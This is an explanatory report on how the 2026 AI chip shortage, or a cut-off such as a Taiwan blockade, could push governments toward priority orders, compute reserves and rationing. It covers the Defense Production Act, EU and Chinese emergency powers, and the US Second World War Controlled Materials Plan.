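# How a chip supply crisis could escalate state competition over AI

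## What a chip supply crisis is and why governments would step in

AI chips are processors for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google has its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Data centres link thousands of these chips into clusters. The clusters' processing power, called compute, limits how capable a model a company can train and how many customers it can serve. A handful of companies make the chips, and in 2026 they could not meet demand.

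A chip supply crisis can be either a shortage or a cut-off. In a shortage, factories keep making chips, perhaps more every year, but demand exceeds supply. In a cut-off, the supply of new chips stops or nearly stops, as it might after a blockade of Taiwan. As of 2026, there is a shortage, but there has not yet been a cut-off. Governments would have reasons to step in during either, but a cut-off would put them in much sharper competition with each other.

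### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips but rely on other companies to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the logic dies, the small pieces of silicon that do the calculating. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90 per cent. In factories called fabs, TSMC builds circuits on silicon discs called wafers, then cuts each wafer into dies. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits, as TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) notes.

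A logic die is of little use without memory that can feed it data fast enough. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of several layers of DRAM, the working memory in phones and laptops. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, according to CNAS, but repeated booms and busts bankrupted one after another.

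The last step, packaging, joins the logic dies and the memory stacks on one base. Nearly every major AI chip is packaged with TSMC's Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS) technique. Packaging limited chip supply more than any other step in 2023. That shortage has since eased, though analysts still cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million because packaging capacity fell short. TSMC therefore dominates two of the steps, and a failure at any step delays the finished chip.

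### The shortage of 2026

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The most advanced AI chips of 2026 come from TSMC's 3-nanometre lines. Those lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 but have run near or above 100 per cent since late 2025, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. Customers have booked the newer 2-nanometre lines through 2028, and they booked all the capacity of one planned Arizona factory before construction began. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make. In June 2026 he told reporters that customers still wanted more than TSMC could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

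AI companies used to get around this limit by outbidding phone makers for the same production slots, which worked while AI was a small part of the market. CNAS finds that production of AI compute now more than triples each year, and on some manufacturing lines few slots are left to take from other buyers.

Building a new fab takes two to four years, sometimes longer, so chip output in 2026 depends on what a few cautious companies spent several years earlier. Many of them had expanded after the COVID-19 pandemic to meet orders that turned out to be double bookings, and in 2023 and 2024 TSMC and the large memory makers invested less than in 2022.

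They are now spending heavily. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report and transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, reports a 2026 budget of $60–64 billion and nearly 20 fabs under construction. New 3-nanometre plants should start production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Taiwan and Japan during 2028. But TSMC may lack the equipment to fill them. At a ceremony in Arizona in early December, Wei told customers that he had no more wafers to share and that ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research had not delivered enough machines. He was joking, and a chipmaker under pressure has an interest in blaming its suppliers. But TSMC's finance chief had also said on the October call that equipment supply was tight, and TechSpot reports that Applied Materials has a backlog and ASML is trying to assemble machines faster.

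Memory is at least as scarce. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 per cent during 2025, according to CNAS. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, August 2026) puts the increase since the previous autumn at roughly fourfold, with a rise of more than 50 per cent in a single quarter. High-bandwidth memory makes the shortage worse, because a gigabyte of it uses three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. A memory maker that supplies an AI customer therefore gives up a larger amount of memory for phones and laptops. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027.

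Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ. In April 2026, Wei said the supply of logic chips would not meet demand until 2027. By October, he said that the gap was still large, that customers kept raising their orders, and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

On memory the spread is wider:

| Forecaster | Date | Expectation |
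|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix's chief executive | early 2026 | Shortage could last until 2030 |
| Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy | September 2026 | Gap narrows significantly in 2027 |
| Industry sources in Taipei | October 2026 | Leading makers' DRAM supply shrinks by 30–50 per cent for two to three quarters; gap widens in 2027 |
| TrendForce | November 2026 | Prices level off in 2027 and fall in 2028 |

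Chiang (2026), in *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*, reported Sigmaintell's view, and Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported the gloomier one from Taipei. TrendForce expects quarterly DRAM price rises to slow from 10–15 per cent at the end of 2026 to 0–5 per cent by the second half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, compared that forecast with the makers' own. The makers benefit if buyers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts, so their dates probably deserve some skepticism. Even on TrendForce's numbers, though, prices stop climbing only in 2027, at several times their 2025 level. A glut is possible after that. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises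 the risk of overcapacity, and fear of this kept the makers from building earlier.

### What could cut supply off

The most serious potential cause is a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it. China claims the island as its territory and has rehearsed blockades in military exercises. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them, while a war could destroy them. People disagree about whether the world's dependence on those fabs makes a war less likely. Some production would continue elsewhere, since TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes 4-nanometre chips and Samsung and Intel run advanced fabs of their own. None of them could replace Taiwan's output quickly, because new plants take years to build and chipmakers have to wait for the machines.

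An earthquake could also stop production, though recent experience suggests the interruption would be short. The magnitude 7.2 earthquake that struck eastern Taiwan in April 2024 was the strongest there in 25 years, but TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its tools running again within ten hours. A similar earthquake directly under one of the main fab sites might do far more damage.

Fabs also depend on materials from a small number of places, and in 2026 a war disrupted the supply of one of them, helium. Chipmakers use helium to draw heat away from chips during production and have no affordable substitute. Around March 2026, Iranian strikes hit a Qatari gas facility and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz effectively stopped, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026). Qatar had supplied about 30 per cent of the world's helium. Taiwan was in the worst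 position of any major buyer, since its chipmakers had bought nearly 88 per cent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026).

Governments soon began to protect their helium supplies. Russia put temporary controls on helium exports in April, and China banned them on 10 July. In *China's temporary helium export ban*, Hsiao (2026) interpreted China's move as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption. In October, the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, two years after the government had finished selling off the federal helium system (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

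Chip production continued despite the disruption. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan turned to the United States, which *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) found from customs data had become their leading source of helium and other noble gases by July. TSMC's revenue for July to September rose 16 per cent on the previous quarter, and the company shipped more wafers. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that one of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, was rationing deliveries. It also quotes SK Hynix's assurance that it faced almost no risk, but that was in March, when the disruption had barely begun. The article, published in November, also quotes a chemist who had heard of no plant closing. The Gulf war badly disrupted the supply of helium but did not cut off the supply of chips,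 apparently because chipmakers held inventories of the gas and another large producer had some to sell. For the chips made on TSMC's most advanced lines, there are no such inventories and no other large producer.

### From a contest over growth to a contest over a fixed total

A country's installed stock is all the AI chips it has in operation. It changes from year to year according to a simple equation:

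next year's stock = this year's stock − failures + new supply

When new supply is large, it outweighs the other terms. If production triples every year, each year's output is about twice that of all earlier years combined. A country with few chips today can then catch up quickly if it gets a good share of the new ones.

Suppose country A has 100 units of compute and country B has 50, and a tenth of each stock fails every year, an assumed rate that keeps the numbers round. In a year of fast growth, factories produce 300 new units, of which A buys 160 and B buys 140.

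| | Country A | Country B | Total | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 150 | 2 to 1 |
| After one year of fast growth | 90 + 160 = 250 | 45 + 140 = 185 | 435 | 1.35 to 1 |
| After one year of cut-off | 90 + 0 = 90 | 45 + 0 = 45 | 135 | 2 to 1 |
| After two years of cut-off | 81 | 40.5 | 121.5 | 2 to 1 |

With fast growth, B closes much of the gap, and A still ends the year with two and a half times the compute it started with. More than two-thirds of the world's compute at the end of the year is new, so the countries compete mainly over orders, factories and export licences. If A lost 16 units in an accident or an attack, it would lose a tenth of a year's purchases, or about five weeks' worth.

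With new supply at zero, B can no longer catch up by buying new chips. To draw level after one year, it would have to get 22.5 of A's 90 units through purchase, smuggling or seizure, and A would lose every unit B gained. If A lost 16 units now, it would have 74 left and no way to replace the lost ones, so a rival could also gain more by destroying chips. A's lead lasts as long as the cut-off does, which A has reason to welcome and B has reason to find intolerable.

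The 2026 shortage lies between these cases. CNAS calls chip allocation zero-sum because every chip that goes to China is one fewer for American and allied buyers. This is true of a single year's output, but both sides' total stocks can still grow over the year, and a buyer who misses out this year can hope to get more chips when the new fabs open.

Some new chips would still be made even in a real cut-off. China makes its own AI chips, though CNAS describes it as short of both quantity and quality, and losing Taiwan's fabs would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones if China's plants kept running. Owners can also keep old machines running longer, as Meta has decided to do with some of its data centres, and better software gets more work out of the same chips. All of this would ease the shortage, but growth would still be far below that of the 2020s.

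### Why governments would step in

Companies already divide scarce chips by bidding up the price. To step in, a government would need some reason to think that the chips are going to the wrong buyers.

One reason for governments to step in is that armed forces and intelligence services use AI to sift through intercepted material, choose targets and find weaknesses in software. A chip used by an advertising company can later be used by an army, so it is hard to tell which sales to a rival are harmless. CNAS argues that even chips that reach only civilian users in China free up other chips for the state.

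Economic dependence gives governments a more ordinary motive to step in. In 2021, carmakers could not finish vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and the industry lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue. AI has since put more money at stake. Five American companies plan to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. A shortage can also push companies towards suppliers that their governments distrust. Apple, Dell and HP have considered buying memory from ChangXin Memory Technologies, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to restrict dealings with ChangXin. Akhter, a lawyer at Microsoft writing in a personal capacity, supports the restriction even though it would keep a cheap supplier out of a very tight market.

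A government that believes a lead in AI may be decisive could see the most drastic measures as justified to secure even a few months' supply of chips. AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors, so a country slightly ahead might pull further ahead until no rival could catch up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in January 2025, when he defended export controls on chips by arguing that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

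Several scholars doubt that a lead in developing AI would be decisive. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding studied earlier industrial revolutions and concluded that countries rose more by spreading a new technology widely through their economies than by leading in its invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to take decades to absorb AI, which would give rivals time to respond to another country's lead in research. Chips would still matter, because a country needs compute to run AI throughout its economy. But a government that accepted these arguments would probably send more of its scarce chips to hospitals and manufacturers and fewer to the companies training the most capable models. It would also have less reason to treat a rival's next big computing cluster as an emergency.

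## Government priority orders and compute reserves

A government can steer scarce chips to particular domestic users by ordering companies to serve those users first, or it can secure its own computing capacity before a crisis. The United States has a well-developed law for issuing priority orders, the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, and presidents have since used it to make vaccines and relieve a baby formula shortage, among other purposes. Title I of the Act contains the powers to compel companies.

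### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Title I of the Act lets the President require a company to perform a contract that serves the national defence before any of its other contracts (U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*). Agencies do this by placing rated orders, the American name for priority orders. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations* describes two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of every unrated order, and a DX order goes ahead of both DO and unrated orders. The Defense Department uses this power routinely, placing roughly 300,000 rated orders a year. According to *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a guide from the American chip foundry SkyWater Technology, conflicting orders with the same rating are filled first in, first out, although the regulation itself ranks them by due date and uses the date of receipt only to break ties.

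A company that needs parts from American suppliers to fill a rated order must place rated orders with them too, according to a Department of Commerce guide (2025). If the Pentagon ordered AI servers from Dell, Dell would pass the rating to Nvidia, and Nvidia would pass it to any American plant that supplied the memory. The rating would not bind TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, because the regulation does not apply abroad. The Pentagon has arrangements with Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other allies to ask their companies for similar treatment, but these are voluntary. A rated order therefore cannot make a Taiwanese fab start a wafer sooner, but it can change who gets the finished chips, since Nvidia would have to fill the rated order first from whatever TSMC delivered.

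Title I also lets the government force a company to accept a contract. The company has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. It may not refuse on the grounds that other customers have already booked its capacity. If it cannot meet the delivery date for some other reason, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may refuse an order if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale or wants something it does not supply.

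Lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act lets the government compel a company to make something new. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) set out the arguments after the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Federal emergency agencies have interpreted the Act as letting them force companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, objects that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly and did not. The Supreme Court has recently been reluctant to find vast powers in ambiguous statutes, which favours Baker's reading, but the question remains largely untested.

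Allocation is the broadest power and the least tested. The President may decide who receives goods, services and the use of facilities, how much they receive and on what terms, when national defence requires it. The allocation orders described in the regulation include set-asides, directives and allotments. A set-aside makes a company keep capacity free for rated orders that have not yet arrived, a directive requires it to do something or to stop, and an allotment caps how much of a good may go to one use. A set-aside could make every cloud company hold back a tenth of its chips, and an allotment could cap the number that frontier labs use for training. The government has barely used this power since it rationed metals during the Korean War, so courts have had few chances to rule on it.

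Title I of the Defense Production Act contains one written limit on the President's powers. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) and *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) both describe these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the text requires them only for control of general distribution. The text also mentions only materials, so a government lawyer might argue that the limit does not cover cloud computing, which is a service.

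Dodge makes a good case that the Act covers both GPUs and cloud services. Since 2003 its definition of national defence has included the protection of critical infrastructure, such as computer systems. But the government can no longer use the Act to requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The lack of this power matters most if the supply of chips is cut off. During a shortage, the government can use rated orders to get new chips ahead of other buyers. If no new chips are arriving, it has to redirect the use of chips already installed, through orders for cloud services or through allocation.

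Title VII of the Defense Production Act offers a less coercive option. After finding a threat to the national defence, the President can bring companies together to make voluntary agreements, and the U.S. Code gives them some protection from antitrust law. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that President Trump made a finding in those words for munitions in June 2026. Chip designers and cloud companies could use the same provision to divide scarce chips among themselves under government supervision.

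### The Act's expiry date

Title I expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. It was due to lapse on 30 September, but a stopgap spending bill moved the date (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill became law in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). At the end of November, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress would most likely pass another stopgap, lasting until February or March. That bill would probably extend the Act too.

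The Defense Production Act was out of force from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, but according to a note by the law firm Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, they can arguably still place rated orders under existing ones. A lapse during a chip crisis would therefore block new claims on chips but leave existing ones in place.

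A pending House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but limit the use of Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. Presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority, so the new condition would probably slow the use of Title I against a chip shortage more than prevent it.

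### A rated order for 20,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company in Virginia rents out 100,000 AI chips, all under contract for the next year at $3 per chip per hour. The Pentagon sends it a DO order for 20,000 chips.

The company's lawyers would first check that the order has a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement certifying that it is for the national defence. If any of these is missing, the order is unrated, and a company that put it ahead of other customers' orders would have no legal protection.

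They would then point out that the company buys chips for its own data centres and sells time on them, so it could refuse the order because it does not supply the chips themselves. The Commerce Department can override such a refusal, but the Pentagon would probably find it easier to order a year's use of 20,000 chips instead. The company normally sells such use, and it could not refuse the order because it had already sold all its capacity. If the Pentagon also wanted a separate, secure hall that would take six months to prepare, the company would have to offer to fill the order from the date the hall was ready.

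To free the chips, the company has to displace some of its unrated customers. The regulation does not rank these customers, so the company can choose whom to cut off. It would probably spare the largest, but any of the others could lose their supply. Dodge quotes a warning, from a Government Accountability Office report on semiconductors, that a defence order might come at the expense of a company making lifesaving medical equipment.

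The cloud company loses little, because the Pentagon pays about $526 million for the year, the same as the displaced customers would have paid, though the company's reputation for reliability suffers. It cannot profit from the government's urgency, because the law forbids it to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. The displaced customers bear most of the cost. If replacement capacity costs $5 an hour, they pay about $350 million extra over the year. If chip supplies were cut off, they might find no capacity at any price, and a frontier lab could lose a training run.

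Cloud customers who lost compute to a priority order could ask for a refund of any fees paid in advance, but they could not expect damages from the cloud company. The Defense Production Act protects a company from liability for the results of complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid, and this protection has no expiry date. It was at issue in the 1970s when Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over late jet deliveries. The manufacturer had put military orders for the Vietnam War first. A jury awarded the airline more than $24 million, but an appeals court overturned the award in 1976.

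Suing the government would probably fail too. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price, but the government requisitioned the mill's entire output for 1918. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. A customer who lost cloud capacity to a rated order would be in much the same position.

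The cloud company has a better chance of challenging the order, but ignoring it would be unwise because wilful refusal is a crime. Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only days. The company could also ask the Commerce Department for hardship relief. A challenge to a plain order for existing cloud services would be weak, but it would be stronger if the Pentagon demanded a product the company had never offered.

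### Emergency powers in the EU and China

The EU's 2023 Chips Act also allows priority orders, but only during a formal crisis stage. The European Commission proposes this stage and the member states' governments vote on it. It can last up to 12 months at a time, and activating it requires evidence of a chip shortage serious enough to harm sectors such as health, energy or defence. The orders bind only plants that have received a special status under the Act or have accepted the obligation in return for public money. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider an order if it lacks the capacity or would face an unreasonable economic burden.

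These orders would do little to secure AI chips. No European plant makes the leading ones, and TSMC's joint venture in Dresden is designed to make 12-nanometre and older generations, which suit cars and industrial machines. The Act also does not let the Commission commandeer time in data centres. In a crisis, the Commission can buy chips on behalf of several member states, which may be more useful for AI, but it would still need a supplier willing to sell.

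China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further than either. If China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened, the legislature's standing committee can order full or partial mobilisation. If state reserves then fall short, the authorities can requisition civilian property, and every organisation and individual must hand it over. The state must return the property afterwards or, if it cannot, pay compensation. It can also take control of whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks. Beijing could therefore take physical possession of a private company's computing cluster, which Washington could not do under the Defense Production Act.

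A war over Taiwan would clearly meet the test for mobilisation. An ordinary market shortage would not, but Chinese officials have less formal ways to influence chip purchases in peacetime. In September 2025, for example, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

### Why chips store worse than oil

Governments can avoid some of this coercion by acquiring compute in advance. In a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked for "strategic compute", meaning chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that would be ready when the government needed them. Lehane argued that new models arrive every few months but data centres take much longer to build, so the government has to secure capacity before it knows exactly what it will run. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory could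 start using OpenAI's o3 model when it became available because a supercomputer was already in place. Lehane does not give a size or price for the reserve. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal, because a government with more compute could buy more of its models.

The letter cites a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. That is large for a government computing programme but only about 1.3 per cent of the almost $700 billion that five American companies plan to spend in 2026. The Defense Production Act also has a fund for purchases, but it can carry over only $750 million from one year to the next. That would buy about 20,000 AI chips at an assumed $35,000 each, leaving little for buildings and power.

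Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which the United States created after the oil embargo of 1973–74, but acknowledges that they differ. One large difference is that stored chips become outdated, whereas crude oil can sit in a salt cavern for decades and still be as useful as fresh oil. If new chips offer 35 per cent more computing per dollar each year, then after three years a stored chip provides about 40 per cent of the computing that the same money would buy in new chips. The government would therefore have to keep replacing the chips in the reserve until a cut-off stopped better ones from arriving.

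Idle chips are also expensive. If chips rent for $3 an hour each, a government that keeps 20,000 of them in a warehouse gives up about $526 million a year in rent. The chips would also need power, cooling and networking before anyone could use them. If the government buys them during a shortage, it takes them from someone who would have used them.

A compute reserve could be a right to take over chips that other people normally use. Unlike oil, which has to stay in storage because using it destroys it, a chip can work all year and still be available in an emergency. The Pentagon has a similar arrangement with airlines called the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines promise aircraft for emergencies in return for government business in peacetime, and the Pentagon called on them during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. A cloud company could rent out chips at a discount to customers who agreed to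 give them up at short notice. If the government covered a discount of one-fifth on 20,000 chips, it would pay about $105 million a year, far less than the cost of leaving them idle.

Such a right would be less useful if the handover were slow, and customers would need time to save their work. Intelligence agencies also could not process secret material on just any commercial machine, so they would probably still want some dedicated clusters, which they could keep in use with their own work.

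South Korea's purchase of GPUs resembles this kind of working reserve more than an oil stockpile. In February 2025 its government announced that it would secure 10,000 advanced GPUs within the year (Lim, 2025, *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs*). The country had owned only about 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023. The government originally planned to buy H100s and the slightly newer H200s. But by the summer it had chosen three Korean cloud companies to buy and run about 13,000 GPUs, most of them from Nvidia's next generation. These GPUs are for researchers and businesses as well as the state.

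### The dispute over memory

In 2026 some industries asked Washington to intervene in the memory shortage. *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* (Uko, 2026) reported in June that a coalition had warned that AI data centres were using so much memory that prices could rise in the car, medical and telecommunications industries. SEMI, a semiconductor trade group, replied with a letter to senior officials, which *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling* (Constantin, 2026) described in July. SEMI argued that steering prices or production would worsen the shortage. It asked the government to leave companies free to sign long-term supply deals, extend tax breaks for American production and give consumers tax credits to offset higher phone and laptop prices. In the sentence quoted from the letter, SEMI warns more narrowly of "prolonging the demand downturn",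 presumably the fall in sales that high prices have caused.

SEMI's members profit from high memory prices, but its argument about investment is sound. Memory makers already fear a glut, and a price cap would give them another reason to delay building fabs. The argument is weaker for the next year or two because new fabs take years to build, so a government that redirected existing output would mainly change who got the memory. Switching production from high-bandwidth memory to standard DRAM might even increase the number of gigabytes produced, since standard DRAM needs much less wafer capacity per gigabyte. Carmakers and hospitals would gain from the switch, and AI companies would get fewer usable chips.

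Washington would also struggle to enforce a rated order for memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of their memory in South Korea, where such an order has no force. Micron is American, but much of its production is in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore.

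## How wartime governments rationed scarce metals

Early in the Second World War, the United States relied heavily on priority orders, which ranked orders for scarce metals, but this system had stopped working by 1942. Its first replacement also failed. Officials then turned to the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each government department a fixed amount of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among its contractors. A government that wanted to ration AI chips would face the same choice between ranking orders and limiting quantities.

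### Why the priority ratings failed

In the summer of 1940, the US government began to rate military orders A, B or C, with ten grades under each letter. A factory had to fill a higher-rated order before a lower one. This worked while military orders were a small part of the economy, because a rated order usually displaced a civilian one. War production made up 2 per cent of American output in 1939 and 10 per cent in 1941, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. Ratings also helped in the shortages of 1973 and early 1974, when defence contractors suffered less than companies without ratings, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

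After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, military orders overwhelmed the rating system. The armed services and other government buyers placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942. That was more than the whole economy had produced in any previous year, according to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the wartime government. The new War Production Board was formally in charge of ratings, but its chairman, Donald Nelson, let the Army and Navy assign them to their own orders. Officers had no reason to hold back on high ratings, since they risked blame if an order they had rated low arrived late. Contractors could also pass their rating on to suppliers for whatever materials they thought they needed.

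This led to priority inflation, in which so many orders had the top rating that it no longer determined which were filled first. In November 1941, officials split the top grade, A-1, into ten finer grades, and they later added AA and AAA above it. They created AAA for emergencies, but buyers placed more than 60,000 orders with that rating. Nelson later compared ratings to paper money losing its value.

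A rating gives an order a place in the queue but does not limit how much the buyer can take. If a mill can roll 100 tons of steel plate in a month and has top-rated orders for 130, the mill cannot tell from the ratings which 30 tons to postpone. Makers of parts such as motors had to go by the date they received each order. The Navy could therefore get electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while the Army waited for equipment it needed at once, according to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the official history.

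A committee at the War Production Board divided each quarter's metal among the services, but the people who issued ratings exceeded its allotments. In June 1942, factories sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications for ratings a week. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort ships. The Navy also insisted on aluminium for ships' furniture when aircraft factories needed the metal, according to Alan Gropman's history *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996).

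### The Production Requirements Plan

In June 1942, the War Production Board ordered metal-using factories to join the Production Requirements Plan. Each factory reported its products, its orders and their ratings, the metal it had in stock and the metal it would need. Officials in Washington added up the requests, compared them with the expected supply and told each factory how much of each material it could buy over the next three months.

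Unlike ratings, this plan limited quantities, and it let officials match one material to another, so that a factory whose copper they had cut would not receive steel it could no longer use. The factories' reports also revealed large surplus stocks. But the work was enormous. *Defensive War* says that the order covered some 30,000 plants, while *Full Tide of War* mentions about 10,000 of the larger contractors. Many makers of common parts could not say how urgent their needs were because they did not know which weapons would use their parts. Critics pointed out that even a factory making a vital bombsight part would have to close if Washington lost its form.

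The Army had its own reason to object, because the plan would have replaced the ratings it controlled. By November, Time magazine was describing the plan as strangled by its own red tape.

The government was also trying to buy more than the country could make, which no method of sharing could fix. In January 1942, the War Production Board added up the services' plans for the year and got about $60 billion, against an estimated capacity of $40 billion. The Army cut its programme for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, which was roughly what it received. *Full Tide of War* treats these cuts as a major first step towards getting the most out of the factories, because excess orders left every factory short of something.

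### The Controlled Materials Plan, step by step

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the War Production Board in September 1942, announced the new plan on 2 November. It controlled only carbon and alloy steel, copper and aluminium. These metals were in short supply and went into almost every weapon. A department that received less of them would have to cut its programmes, and would then need less of everything else. Other materials stayed under the rating system, though officials could add them to the plan later.

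The plan started with a bill of materials, a list of the metal needed to make one tank, truck or ship. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) required the list to include the metal that would become scrap and, if a government department asked, how many months before completion the factory needed each delivery. Departments, which the plan called claimant agencies, used these lists to work out how much metal to request. There were seven agencies at first, including the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission, the office that supplied the Allies and the office that represented civilians. Later there were twelve, according to *Full Tide of War*.

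The War Production Board compared agencies' requests for metal with its forecast of supply, and its Requirements Committee gave each agency an allotment of each metal for the quarter. The agency had to fit its programmes to its allotment. If the Army wanted 1,000 trucks, each needing three tons of steel, but received only 2,550 of the 3,000 tons it requested, it could order 850 trucks or take steel from another programme to make up the shortfall. To order 850, it gave the truck maker an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket. A truck maker that used two tons per truck and bought axles containing the third would keep 1,700 tons of the allotment and pass 850 tons to the axle maker. Both sent the number to a steel mill with their orders, and the mill reported its shipments to the Board. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

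The War Production Board gave allotments directly to makers of products that no single agency sponsored, such as common parts sold to many industries. Ratings also remained in use, because an allotment set how much a buyer could have but not whose order a factory should fill first. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) argued that without ratings, disputes over deliveries would go to "the man with the loudest voice".

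Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, took figures for the last quarter of 1943 from the War Production Board's own reports:

| | Agencies requested | Expected supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper, excluding alloys (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
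| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

Requests for steel exceeded the expected supply by more than a quarter, partly because agencies expected cuts and asked for extra. The Board allotted more steel than it expected the mills to make, perhaps to press them to produce more. The agencies then passed on less of all three metals than they had received, so they probably weren't desperate for metal.

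The plan could not ration finished parts, so a shipyard might have all the steel it needed and still lack valves or motors. The War Production Board was already scheduling production of some scarce parts, such as compressors, and in February 1943 it extended this control to more of them. It could move orders from an overloaded factory to one with spare capacity. That June it also began tracing parts to the ships or tanks they were for, but it stopped in early 1944 because the tracing took too much paperwork.

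On 1 July 1951, during the Korean War, the government revived the Controlled Materials Plan. It again covered steel, copper and aluminium, but at first only for defence production. Time reported that civilian manufacturers would have to compete for whatever was left.

### Did the plan work?

For decades, most historians gave the plan much of the credit for American war production. Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that it had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". The yearly figures seemed to support this. The Board's measure of munitions output, at constant prices, rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943.

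Landon-Lane and Rockoff used monthly figures instead and found that munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. They also found, by testing for changes in growth, that total munitions output began to grow faster in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and more slowly in late 1943 or early 1944. Between those dates, growth sped up only for ammunition, in February 1943, before the plan's trial period began. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium in October, after which mills made less because they had fewer orders.

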